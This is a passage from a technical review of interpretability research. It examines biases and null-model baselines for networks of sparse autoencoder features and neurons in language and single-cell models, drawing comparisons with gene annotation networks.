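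The results support both explanations. In *Genome-wide generation and systematic phenotyping of knockout mice* (2013), genes with no previous publications were as likely to show effects as known ones, so a lack of literature is not good evidence that a gene does little. But genes do differ greatly in how much they affect. Of the 3,268 disabled genes in *Genic constraint against nonsynonymous variation across the mouse genome* (2023), 11 percent had no detectable effect and 69 percent affected more than one test. The share of tests a gene affected correlated at 0.64 with constraint, a measure of how strongly natural selection has removed changes to the gene. Constraint is estimated from genetic variation, so research attention cannot easily explain this correlation. *Large-scale mouse mutagenesis identifies novel genes affecting vertebral anatomy* (2026) reports between 0 and 77 effects per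 gene across 8,539 genes, with a median of 3, although not every gene received every test.

Some genes therefore really do more than others, but it is less clear that these are the genes with the most annotations. A direct test would compare the number of effects each gene has in a uniform screen with the number of GO functions it had before the screen. The finding about unpublished genes is not a direct test, because it covers only whether a gene has any effect, not how many it has.

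### How automatic labeling favors some features

Feature networks avoid part of this problem. Researchers run every feature on the same text, so no feature gains links because someone tested it more often. Most of the bias enters through the labels. (Kendiukhov's Geneformer features are an exception, because their labels come from GO and similar databases. A feature that responds to little-studied genes may go unlabeled there even if those genes clearly belong together.)

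Automatic labeling usually relies on a small sample of strong activations. A feature that is active on 0.1 percent of tokens will be active about 2,000 times in a sample of 2 million tokens. If the labeling model is shown 15 of those activations, it sees less than 1 percent of them. If the feature responds strongly to one thing and weakly to several others, the label will probably describe only the strong response. Rarer features may not even have 15 activations in the sample.

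The passages are also often short. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) cut each passage to the activating token and ten tokens on either side, and found that many features no longer activated on their own examples. These features depend on text further away, so a label based on short excerpts would leave out what activates them.

Labels of this kind should also describe topics better than computations, because the labeling model is given the passages where a feature is active but not the feature's effect on the output. For example, a feature might be active when the model is about to repeat a name from earlier in a document. Its passages might come from court reports, recipes and football news, and the earlier mention of the name may fall outside the excerpt, so a labeling model could easily find no pattern. The same procedure would give a good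 label to a feature for football, because its meaning is visible in a few nearby words.

The usual test of a label may not reveal that it is too broad. Suppose a feature is active on citations in chemistry papers, but its label is "scientific writing". A researcher mixes 100 passages that activate the feature with 100 random passages, two of which are scientific. A model that uses the label to predict which passages activate the feature would select the 100 that do and the two other scientific ones, so 99 percent of its predictions would be correct. If the researcher replaced the random passages with parts of chemistry papers that contain no citations, the model would select those too, and only half of its predictions would be correct.

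GO has labels like this as well. Phan and colleagues found that 36 percent of proteins with a molecular function on record had only one, "protein binding". They measured how informative annotations are in bits, using the formula

$$\text{information} = \log_2 \frac{1}{p}$$

where $p$ is the probability that a protein has the annotation. "Protein binding" carries just 0.15 bits, which means that about 90 percent of the proteins have it.

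The same measure could work for feature labels. Among 16,384 features, a label that fits half of them carries 1 bit of information, while a label that fits only one carries 14. A network that recovers many 1-bit labels may score well without helping anyone understand a particular feature.

### Features that miss matching texts

Even an accurate description of the passages that activate a feature doesn't show how often the feature fails to activate on similar ones. Feature sensitivity measures this as the share of new, similar texts that activate the feature. If researchers wrote those texts from the feature's label, a low score could mean that either the label was wrong or the feature was unreliable. Tian and colleagues instead gave a language model 15 activating passages for each feature, without a label, had it write ten similar texts, and counted how many activated the feature. In early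 trials, adding automatically generated labels to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. After reading samples, the researchers attributed this to labels that were too general or imprecise.

Most features scored well on sensitivity. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features for Gemma-2-2b, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in SAEs with about a million features. Sensitivity also declined with SAE size in all seven types of SAE tested.

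A good interpretability score did not guarantee high sensitivity. Among 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test of interpretability, 82 were active on half or fewer of their new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the new texts were poor examples, human raters compared 62 that had failed to activate their feature with real activating passages, without knowing which were which. They rated 79 percent of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's other examples, close to the 83 percent for real passages, so most of the failures seem to come from the features rather than the texts.

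These averages are probably too high for an SAE as a whole. Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that were often inactive on their own shortened passages, which removed 79 percent of the features in the largest SAEs. The excluded features include many of the hardest to label, where a researcher would most want help from neighbors.

Low sensitivity also weakens the network. If two features should both be active on a passage and each has a sensitivity of 0.85, they will both be active only about 72 percent of the time, assuming they miss passages independently. At a sensitivity of 0.5, the figure is 25 percent. Absorption can further reduce how often a general feature and its special cases are active together. A link can therefore be missing because a feature is unreliable, even if the two features are related.

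### When labels and links come from the same texts

In genomics, gene annotations and the links between genes often come from the same publications. In a co-activation network with automatic labels, the labels and links come from the same kind of evidence by design. Each label summarizes the texts that activate a feature, and each link joins features that are active in the same texts. Neighbors will therefore tend to have similar labels even if they have different functions in the model.

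Suppose a researcher runs 10,000 blocks of text through a model, of which 200 come from chemistry papers. One feature tracks citations in these papers and is active in 160 of the 200 blocks. Another tracks compound names and is active in 180. Neither is active anywhere else. If the two features are unrelated within chemistry papers, they should be active together in about 144 blocks.

| Blocks compared | Citation feature | Compound feature | Both active | Expected by chance | Phi |
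| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 10,000 | 160 | 180 | 144 | 2.9 | 0.85 |
| The 200 from chemistry papers | 160 | 180 | 144 | 144 | 0 |

Across the whole collection, the two features are strongly correlated (phi = 0.85), entirely because both occur only in chemistry papers. Within those papers, phi is 0, so knowing that one feature is active gives no information about the other.

A labeling model may label both the citation feature and the compound feature "chemistry research" if it sees passages from chemistry papers for each. If the researcher then hides the citation feature's label, the labels of the compound feature and other neighbors will lead to the prediction "chemistry research", which will be counted as a success. But the citation feature might help the model under study predict surnames and years, while the compound feature helps it complete chemical names, and neither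 function can be inferred from the other.

More precise labels would reduce the problem. If the labels were "citations" and "names of compounds", the vote would fail and the researcher would see that neighbors can have different functions. The circularity is therefore strongest when the labels are broad and the windows of text are wide. Labels can still disagree despite it, as some do in Balcells and colleagues' GPT-2 network.

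Using separate texts for the labels and the links would prevent a few unusual passages from influencing both, but it would not solve the problem, because each set would still contain chemistry papers in which both features are active. Labels based on what each feature adds to the model's output would be a more independent check. The citation feature's label would then mention surnames and years, the compound feature's label would mention parts of chemical names, and a vote from one to the other would give the wrong label.

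## Hubs and unstable neighbors in networks of learned features

Repeated testing creates hubs in gene networks but not in feature networks. However, some features are active almost everywhere and can end up linked to almost every other feature. Neighbors are also unstable, because training a second SAE on the same model gives a different set of features. Genomics doesn't have this problem, since the genes in a cell stay the same whichever method a researcher uses.

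### Firing rates

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured how often features fire in more than 600 SAEs of seven designs. Typically, only 0.02 to 0.04 percent of an SAE's features were active on more than 90 percent of tokens, which would be three to seven features in an SAE with 16,384. The highest share was 10.18 percent, in an SAE trained on one of the small open Pythia models. That would be nearly 1,700 features at the same size.

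How often the most common feature is active depends heavily on the design of the SAE. In four of the designs, it was typically active on at least 99 percent of tokens. In TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features on each token and set the rest to zero, it was active on about 60 percent. In many of the SAEs, the ten most common features accounted for a larger share of total activation when fewer features were active at once, so allowing fewer features per token doesn't necessarily spread activity more evenly.

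Whether a very common feature becomes a hub depends on how the researcher measures links. Suppose one feature is active on 95 percent of tokens and another, unrelated to it, on 0.1 percent. The common feature is active on about 95 percent of the rare one's tokens, so their overlap coefficient is about 0.95, and it will be similarly high for almost every other rare feature. Phi for the same pair is about zero. Even if the common feature were active on all of the rare one's tokens, phi would be only about 0.007. The common feature is therefore a hub in a network built with the overlap coefficient but almost isolated in one built with phi.

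Even with phi, a feature's degree depends on its firing rate. Phi can be high only between features with similar rates, so a feature with a typical rate has more potential partners than one with an unusual rate. Wide text windows worsen this by making common features even more common.

### Are dense features noise?

Researchers call a feature dense if it is active on a large share of tokens. One reason to discard them is that SAE training is supposed to produce sparse features, so a feature that is active on most tokens may be an artifact. Such a feature also can't pick out a narrow concept the way a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge does.

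Zhang and Wang's results slightly support this view. They asked a language model to rank three passages by how strongly a feature was active on them, using only the feature's description. For the quarter of features that contributed the largest share of activation, the ranking was right 61.8 percent of the time, compared with 64.1 percent for the rest and about 17 percent for guessing. The gap is small, and it persisted among features with similar firing rates, so firing rate itself may not be the cause.

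Sun and Stolfo (2025) tested the artifact explanation more directly in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. If dense features came from the training procedure, new ones should appear whatever activations the SAE learns from. They removed the part of the activations that the dense features represented and retrained the SAEs. This suppressed new dense features, which suggests that density comes from the model's own activations. They identified functions for several groups of dense features, including tracking position in the text, marking parts of speech and regulating how spread out the model's predictions are.

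Many dense features come in pairs that point in opposite directions, plausibly because an SAE's strengths can't be negative, so it needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. If one feature in a pair is active on 60 percent of tokens and the other on 35 percent, and they are never active together, their phi is −0.90. Most co-activation networks leave out negative links, so they would not connect these two features even though both concern the same quantity.

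A dense feature can have a real function and still be a poor guide to what its neighbors mean. If an unlabeled feature links to a dense feature that tracks position in the text, a neighbor vote may suggest "position" as the unlabeled feature's meaning, but thousands of other features would have the same link. Multifunctional genes cause the same problem because they have real functions but still lead to generic predictions. Researchers can reasonably leave dense features out when transferring labels, but an explanation of how the model works has to include them.

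### Causal hubs in a single-cell model

Features can become hubs through causal links as well as by firing together. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, built a network of causal links between features of Geneformer, the model of gene activity whose modules came up earlier. For each feature traced, a program set its strength to zero at one layer, ran the rest of the model and measured the change in every feature of the later layers. It recorded a link if the change was larger than half a standard deviation and sufficiently consistent.

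This first study traced 120 features, 30 in each of four layers, all chosen because they had good annotations. The five features with the most links were all in layer 0, the earliest, and a feature for organizing the Golgi apparatus had the most, 8,028. Kendiukhov describes such features as broadcasting to the rest of the model. But features in earlier layers have more later layers to affect.

| Layer of the traced features | Later layers measured | Average links per feature | Links per later layer |
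| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 17 | 2,459 | 145 |
| 5 | 12 | 1,389 | 116 |
| 11 | 6 | 1,033 | 172 |
| 15 | 2 | 615 | 308 |

Features in layer 15 had the most links per layer measured. Effects fade with distance, so this comparison favors late features, but layer 15 also leads if we count only links to the next layer. A feature's number of links depends partly on how many layers researchers checked, a bias similar to the one that arises when they use some proteins as bait more often than others.

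Choosing only annotated features could also have biased the results. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, therefore traced all 4,065 features in layer 5 that were active often enough to test. These features had 1,393,850 links, an average of 343 each, and 72 of them had more than 1,000.

The paper's figures suggest a milder imbalance than its term "hub-dominated" implies. The 20 largest hubs have 32,044 links in total. The other 52 features with more than 1,000 links have at most 1,327 each, so all 72 together account for only 6 to 7 percent of the links, though they make up 1.8 percent of the features. Removing them all would leave at least 92 percent of the links.

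Eight of the 20 largest hubs had no biological annotation. We would expect about nine in a random group of 20, because 46 percent of all the features traced lacked annotations. Hubs are therefore not labeled less often than other features, although Kendiukhov presents the eight as a striking sign of annotation bias and concludes that unannotated hubs dominate the network. The study does demonstrate bias in the earlier choice of features, because tracing only annotated ones would have missed those eight hubs and nearly half of the layer.

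The exhaustive study reports 27 times as many links as the selective one, but this ratio is hard to interpret. The exhaustive study attributes the selective study's total of 52,116 links to 30 features, while the selective paper gives that total for all 120 features, and its counts by layer add up to about three times that number. The studies also differ in design. The selective one used 200 cells and measured 12 layers after layer 5, while the exhaustive one used 20 cells and measured three layers.

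Comparing the same pairs of layers is more informative. From layer 5 to layer 6, the well-annotated features averaged 191 links each and the full set averaged 171. From layer 5 to layer 17, the averages were 62 and 63. The comparison is approximate because the cells differed, but well-annotated features don't seem to have many more links than others.

In human gene networks, by contrast, genes with more partners tended to have more recorded functions. One likely reason for the difference is that Kendiukhov's program applied the same test to every feature in layer 5. The comparison is limited because the feature result concerns whether a feature has any annotation, while the gene result concerns how many functions each gene has. The exhaustive study also doesn't test whether degree rises with firing rate. This seems likely, since removing a feature that is active more often should disturb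 more of the later computation.

### Do causal neighbors share a meaning?

Kendiukhov's selective study gives two reasons to think that the causal links are meaningful. The first is that 52.9 percent of links between annotated features connect features that share at least one biological term. Kendiukhov argues that this is far above chance because there are thousands of possible terms. But some linked features share more than 100 terms, so a feature's list of terms can be very long, and two long lists may easily share a term by chance.

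The second is agreement with a separate co-activation network. Between 91 and 95 percent of the later features with a causal link also had a co-activation link, which the paper says validates both methods. The table compares these percentages with the share of all 4,608 features in the same layer that had a co-activation link.

| Layers | Share of all features with a co-activation link | Share of causally linked features with one |
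| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 5 | 89.0% | 90.6% |
| 5 to 11 | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| 11 to 17 | 91.3% | 91.7% |

The overlap is almost exactly what chance would produce. The comparison also covers only the receiving end of each link, because the two networks started from different earlier features. The comparison therefore gives no evidence that features active together affect one another.

In the exhaustive study, Kendiukhov removed three features at once and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. For features annotated with the same pathway, the combined effect was 59 percent of the sum, so the effects overlapped a lot. In the one group that mixed two pathways, DNA damage and cell division, it was 56 percent. Sharing an annotation did not make the effects overlap more, though one mixed group is weak evidence, especially as these two pathways are related.

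### Splitting, absorption and hedging

A researcher studying a gene network may be wrong about a link but can usually be confident that both genes exist. An SAE's features, however, depend on its size, training penalty and random starting point, and three common effects of training can create or hide neighbors.

In feature splitting, a larger SAE has several narrow features where a smaller one had a single general feature. Suppose an unlabeled feature for laboratory glassware has three equally strong neighbors, labeled "chemistry", "cooking" and "medicine". Its chemistry score is 1/3. If a larger SAE has four chemistry features instead of one, all linked to the glassware feature just as strongly, the score doubles to 4/6 even though the language model hasn't changed.

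Split features don't always become neighbors of each other. Zhang and Wang describe a form of splitting they call sharding, in which two features push the model's activations in nearly the same direction but are active in different contexts. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one feature was active around the word "the" and another around possessives such as "whose". The first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only seven times (a Jaccard value of 0.019). Adding either feature's direction to the model's activations made the word "aim" more likely, and the two had very similar effects across prompts (a cosine similarity of 0.94, where 1 is identical). These features would be linked in a network based on direction but not in one based on co-activation.

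This pair was hand-picked, but the pattern is not rare. Among pairs of features with similar directions, an average of 21.5 percent were active at largely separate positions. In another 15.3 percent, one feature was active almost only where the other was.

Absorption also moves links from one feature to another. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of a feature for cities in the United States that fails to activate on New York and Detroit because each has its own feature. In a network built from single tokens, links that depend on those two cities would go to the specific features, and the general feature's neighbors would reflect only the remaining cities.

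Chanin and colleagues describe a different fault, which they call hedging, that occurs when an SAE is too small to have a feature for every concept. If two concepts are correlated and only one gets a feature, that feature also absorbs part of the other concept's direction. They demonstrate this with a single-feature SAE and two concepts, a parent and a child that never occurs without it. In one example, the parent occurs alone on 30 percent of tokens and with the child on 10 percent.

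Suppose the feature's direction is the parent's direction plus $r$ times the child's, scaled to length 1. If both concepts have strength 1 and unrelated directions, and we ignore the SAE's offset and sparsity penalty, the average squared error is

$$E(r) = 0.5 - \frac{0.3 + 0.1(1+r)^2}{1+r^2}$$

The 0.5 is the average squared length of the activations, and the fraction is the part the feature can reproduce. A pure parent feature has $r = 0$ and an error of 0.10, but the error is lowest, about 0.07, when $r$ is about 0.3. Training therefore favors a feature that mixes in some of the child, even though a pure one would be easier to interpret.

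In a network based on direction, hedging can create false neighbors. If features for chemistry and for school timetables both mix in the direction of a missing concept, such as science lessons, they will point in more similar directions than the two concepts do. Hedging can also add co-activation links, because a feature that contains part of the missing concept may activate when that concept occurs alone, and so become linked to the features that activate alongside it.

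To measure hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, added 64 new features to each and continued training. For comparison, they gave the original SAEs the same extra training without new features. If an old feature had contained part of a concept that now had its own feature, the old feature's direction should shift along the new one's. The old features did shift more along the new features' directions than along random directions. The effect was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer, but was still present at 65,536, the largest size tested.

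Adding nodes to this kind of network therefore changes the existing nodes. No SAE size avoids the problem, because hedging gets worse in smaller SAEs and absorption gets worse in larger ones.

### The same model with another seed

Even two SAEs of the same size and design can differ, because training starts from random values set by a number called the seed. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (a separate study from the one on lobes), trained TopK SAEs on two adjacent layers of Pythia-70M with six different seeds and measured how well one seed's network could be reconstructed from another's. The networks were attribution graphs, whose links estimate how much a feature's score in the next layer would change if an earlier feature's strength changed slightly.

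The reconstruction score is 1 minus the squared error divided by the squared size of the original graph. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than a graph with no links. Matching each feature to at most one counterpart in the other SAE gave a score of 0.22. Writing each feature as a combination of a few features from the other SAE raised it to 0.57. A single counterpart was enough to fit only a fifth of the feature directions.

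These results are a reason not to transfer a label from one particular neighbor, because that neighbor may not exist in an SAE trained with a different seed. They don't show that the result of the vote would change. If one SAE has a feature for acids and another spreads the same information over three chemistry features, the links differ, but an unlabeled neighbor might still get the label "chemistry". Li compared the strengths of links, not the labels of features, so a researcher would have to repeat the vote with several seeds to see whether its result changes.

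Much of the instability comes from the rule that decides which features count as active. When Li compared graphs only on the features active in the first SAE, combinations scored 0.85. The score fell to 0.47 when the second SAE's graph was also limited to its own active features. Restoring the 10 percent of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73 percent of the drop, while restoring a random 10 percent recovered 11 percent. The information was largely present in both SAEs, but features near the cutoff were active in one and inactive in the other. A similar drop occurred between two SAEs that had the same starting values and differed only in the order of their training data.

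Gene networks showed a related instability, since the critical edges in yeast did not recur in humans. But those networks describe different organisms, whereas Li's SAEs all describe the same two layers of one model.

The cutoff can also distort causal links. In 74 to 89 percent of cases across five public pairs of TopK SAEs, setting one feature to zero changed which features were active in the next layer. A feature that rises just past the cutoff jumps from zero to a substantial strength, even if the underlying change is tiny. Features that crossed the cutoff accounted for 73 to 84 percent of the total squared change in strengths, but only 5 percent in a pair of SAEs without a fixed number of active features.

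Geneformer's SAEs are also TopK SAEs, with 32 features active at a time. Some of Kendiukhov's 1.39 million links may therefore exist because one feature displaced another from the 32, rather than because the model uses one to compute the other. Requiring consistent effects should remove some of these links, but neither study shows how many remain.

### Reading neurons directly

Late in 2026, several researchers argued for going back to the model's own neurons. This would remove the sparse autoencoder (SAE), along with feature splitting, absorption, hedging and the differences between SAEs trained from different seeds. Cammarata's essay makes the general case for neurons, and Arora and colleagues had already traced causal circuits using them.

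Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, provide more detailed evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2 percent of expert activations on each token raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. Most neurons had one main role, judging by the circuits they took part in. Descriptions of the neurons predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether they would fire on a passage, but the test was easy because the comparison was with random text. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

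Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning if researchers move it to most other layers. This would make it easier to compare neighbors across layers than with SAEs, which researchers usually train separately for each layer. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap also report that neurons steer a model's behavior about as well as trained methods, but usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

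Neurons may be less sparse and less selective than they appear. inneratom-ai calculates that when the expert that processes every token is included, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under the same rule, not 7.8 percent. In two other models of this type, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the model assigns tokens to experts. Nobody has yet reported checking for this in the Qwen model.

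The second is that neurons may not be the right units for everything in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects no superposition in neurons but something like it in the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Kendiukhov and Li both trained their SAEs on the residual stream. If Linsefors is right, we would still need some other way to interpret the residual stream, even if neurons are free of superposition.

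A network of neurons would at least have the same nodes for everyone who studies a given model. If two groups disagreed about a neuron's neighbors, they would have to be using different text, link measures or thresholds, all of which they could compare. Retraining the language model might still change the neurons, but that change would come from the model rather than the tool used to read it.

Building the network from neurons would make some of the other problems worse. By inneratom-ai's count, the largest Gemma 3 model needs an average of about 4,600 neurons per token in each of its 62 layers, while the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had fewer than 300 active features. On each token, 300 active units form about 45,000 pairs, and 4,600 form more than 10 million. The units in most of these pairs presumably have little to do with each other, so a neuron network would depend even more on correcting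 for firing rate and deciding which links are strong enough to keep.

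## Baselines and null models for a feature network

In a network of SAE features or neurons, some links will arise by chance, and others will be real but useless for inferring meaning. Null models help separate these cases. For example, if artificial data with the same firing rates as the real data gives equally good results, firing rates are enough to explain them. What a researcher learns from beating a null model therefore depends on which properties of the real data the null model keeps.

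| Control | Keeps | Destroys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permuted labels | The network and the number of features with each label | Any relation between a feature's label and its links, including its degree |
| Activations shuffled over all tokens | Each feature's firing rate | All co-activation beyond chance |
| Activations shuffled within documents | Firing rates, and how often each feature is active in each document | Co-activation beyond what shared documents produce |
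| Degree-preserving rewiring | Each feature's number of links | Which features it links to |
| SAE with random directions or activations | The language model and the text | Part of what the SAE learned |
| SAE trained on a random transformer | The text and the model's architecture | Everything the language model learned |

The order is only roughly from weakest to strongest, because the bottom two controls test the features themselves and the others test links and labels.

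### Permuted labels

The weakest control keeps the network fixed and reassigns the labels at random. If 20 features have the label "chemistry", 20 random features get it instead, and the researcher repeats the neighbor vote. As with genes, beating this null doesn't rule out an effect of hubs.

Null models based on random permutation can be very easy to beat. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) matched features between SAEs trained on the same image model from different seeds, then tested whether the effect of ablating a feature carried over to its match. In three settings, 54, 230 and 356 of 512 matched pairs passed, while none of 4,608 randomly permuted pairs did. The comparison rules out random matching, but the paper acknowledges that it does not isolate any effect of what the SAEs learned.

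*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) reports a similar result. It reassigned each feature's activations to a different feature using one fixed permutation, and the SAEs then reconstructed the activations of three language models much less accurately. But an SAE whose features made no sense to a person could be just as sensitive to the permutation, so the result is not evidence that the features are interpretable.

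A stricter version permutes labels only among features with similar firing rates and degrees. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (Kendiukhov, 2026) used a similar control to test whether two single-cell models represent which genes regulate which. The control sorted gene pairs into five levels of coexpression and five of degree, then permuted the regulatory labels only within each of the 25 combinations.

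Researchers who report the best of many results need to compare it with the best result from each permutation. If they test 200 labels and report the highest AUC, the average AUC under permutation is too low a standard. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) makes this comparison correctly when it looks for the SAE feature whose average activation differs most between two groups of inputs. The choice of statistic also matters. When the paper divided the differences by their standard deviation, random labels seemed to do better than the real ones, because under random labels that standard deviation was mostly noise.

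### Shuffled activations

A second kind of null model rebuilds the network after randomly shuffling each feature's activation strengths across tokens, independently of the other features. Every feature keeps its firing rate, but two features now overlap only by chance.

If the network links features that appear in the same blocks of text, this shuffle can overstate chance overlap, because real activations come in bursts. Suppose two features are each active on 100 tokens, in bursts of ten, so that each appears in about 10 of 10,000 blocks. By chance they should share 0.01 blocks on average. Shuffling over tokens breaks up the bursts, so each feature now appears in about 100 blocks and they share about one. That estimate is a hundred times too high and could hide a real link.

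Shuffling whole blocks avoids this. Neuroscientists have the same problem with bursts of neural activity and often use a circular shift, which moves each neuron's whole record by a random amount and wraps the end around to the beginning. Bursts stay intact, but their timing no longer matches that of other neurons. *CANNs* (2026), a software toolkit, applies this shift to recordings of neurons.

The toolkit's documentation also warns that with $S$ shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(S+1)$. Fifty shuffles can't give a value below about 0.02, which is far too high for a network with millions of possible links. Kendiukhov kept a link between two Geneformer features only if it passed a permutation test at p < 0.001. But 4,608 features form about 10.6 million pairs, so if the threshold applied to each pair separately, about 10,600 links would pass even if all the features were unrelated.

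A shuffle over all the text also destroys topics. Features that share only a topic, like the earlier ones for citations and compound names, will easily beat it. To control for topic, a researcher can shuffle each feature's activations only within each document. If features $i$ and $j$ are active on $n_{id}$ and $n_{jd}$ of the $N_d$ tokens in document $d$, the number of tokens they should share is

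$$E_{ij} = \sum_d \frac{n_{id}\,n_{jd}}{N_d}$$

Suppose two features are each active on 50 tokens in a set of ten 1,000-token documents. All of these tokens are in the same document, and the features are active together on three of them. Shuffling activations across all the text gives an expected overlap of 0.25 tokens, so the real overlap looks 12 times the chance level. Shuffling only within documents gives an expected overlap of 2.5 tokens, so the real overlap is only 1.2 times the chance level.

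This control requires links measured at a finer scale than the document. If each document is a single block, shuffling blocks within documents changes nothing. Li and colleagues took at most four blocks from each document, so two features that each appear in one of the four would still coincide in a quarter of shuffles. When a document covers several topics, some of the overlap above this null will still come from topic alone.

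### Degree-preserving rewiring

Shuffled activations test whether links exist. Rewiring tests whether it matters which features they connect. The usual method is an edge-swap algorithm, which Zietz and colleagues extended to several types of network:

1. Pick two links at random, A–B and C–D, listing the ends of each in random order.
2. Propose replacing them with A–D and C–B.
3. Reject the proposal if it would link a feature to itself or duplicate an existing link. Otherwise, make the swap.
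4. Repeat until the share of original links still in the network stops falling.

The share of original links that survive rewiring doesn't always fall to near zero. Zietz and colleagues found that dense networks keep more of their original links, and the extended version of their paper, *xswap manuscript* (Zietz, Himmelstein and colleagues, 2024), adds that networks with large hubs can too. Feature networks that use wide text windows may be dense and full of hubs. The rewired network would then resemble the real one, so the real network's failure to outperform it would mean little.

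Repeating the whole procedure many times gives the edge prior, the frequency with which two nodes are linked when only degrees matter. Zietz and colleagues also give an approximation that needs no rewiring. For a network that links features in one layer to features in the next, let $u_i$ be the number of links from earlier feature $i$, $v_j$ the number of links to later feature $j$, and $m$ the total number of links. Then

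$$P_{ij} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r_{ij}^2}}, \qquad r_{ij}=\frac{m+1-u_i-v_j}{u_i v_j}$$

In a network with 50,000 links, two features with 5 and 4 links have a probability of about 0.0004 of being linked by chance, so a link between them is surprising. The probability is about 0.10 for features with 100 and 50 links. For hubs with 1,000 and 500 links, it is above 0.99, so a link between them is almost no evidence of a shared meaning.

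Multiplying the degrees of two nodes ranks pairs in nearly the same order as counting how often each pair is linked after random rewiring, with a rank correlation above 0.98 in all 20 biomedical networks tested. The product is therefore good enough for a baseline ranking. But only the rewiring frequencies were consistently accurate as probabilities, so a researcher who wants to subtract the effect of degree from each link needs those frequencies.

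A null model that matches the network's degrees is not always an adequate baseline. Hui and Wang (2026), in *Hub Neighbor-Degree Diagnostics for Sparse Random Graphs*, show that networks with nearly the same degree distribution can differ in whether their hubs link mostly to other hubs or mostly to nodes with few links. They propose comparing the average degree of a hub's neighbors with the average that the null model predicts.

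Feature networks probably need a similar check for firing rate. Because phi favors pairs with similar rates, rare features will mostly have rare neighbors, and rewiring removes this pattern. If most chemistry features are rare, the real network could beat the rewired ones just because its links join features with similar rates. One remedy is to allow a swap only when B and D, the features that change places, have similar firing rates. In a weighted network, the two links should also have similar weights, because an ordinary swap preserves the number of a feature's links but not their total strength.

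### Partly random SAEs

All these controls take the features as given. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether standard SAE tests can distinguish learned features from partly random ones. They trained SAEs with some components fixed at random values and compared them with fully trained SAEs. The main scores were close: 0.87 for the partly random SAEs against 0.90 for the fully trained ones on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing.

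The interpretability score is the accuracy on the usual test of a feature's description, here using 100 passages, half of which activate the feature. Probing measures how well the single best feature identifies a concept, such as the sentiment of a review. Chance is 0.5 on both. Causal editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language its people speak.

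No single baseline produced all of these scores. The table gives the results for one common SAE design on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2b.

| SAE | Random part | Probing | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | None | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | Every feature's direction | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Directions must stay near random starting values | 0.66 | 0.73 |
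| Frozen encoder | The projections that determine when features are active | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder comes close to the fully trained SAEs on probing but does much worse on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder comes close on editing but does much worse on probing. Across all the models and layers tested, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three seeds per comparison, the lack of a significant difference in the rest doesn't show that the scores were equal.

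The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, but a direction at that limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a concept it was initially orthogonal to. When Korznikov and colleagues tried a limit of 0.95, which allows much less learning, probing scores fell only to 0.64 and editing scores to 0.68. These results still support their main point that good scores on these tests are weak evidence that an SAE found the model's own features.

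They also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all among the most common. The fourth recovered 43 percent. Rare features in real SAEs may therefore be the least likely to correspond to anything in the model, and researchers might hope to label these features from their neighbors.

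The right baseline for a feature network depends on how its features are linked. A co-activation network should be compared with one built from the frozen encoder, because both decoder baselines still learn when each feature should be active, so their co-activation networks could contain a lot of learned structure. The frozen encoder was also the weakest baseline on interpretability, with only about 30 percent of its features scoring above 0.7. If its network still recovered labels as well as the trained SAE's did, the trained network's success would not depend on having learned when features should be active. A network that links features by their directions should be compared with one built from the frozen decoder.

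### Random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model instead of the SAE. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings, especially in the larger models, descriptions of the random copies' features predicted activations about as well as descriptions of the trained models' features. As a control, they also replaced each word's usual input vector in the trained model with random noise, and the descriptions' scores fell to near chance.

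The difference between the two controls suggests an explanation. A random transformer still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can learn a feature for that word, and the feature is easy to describe. Noise removes even this regularity. Heap and colleagues found that features from random models did tend to respond to only one or a few tokens. The range of tokens grew wider in the later layers of trained models but not of random ones.

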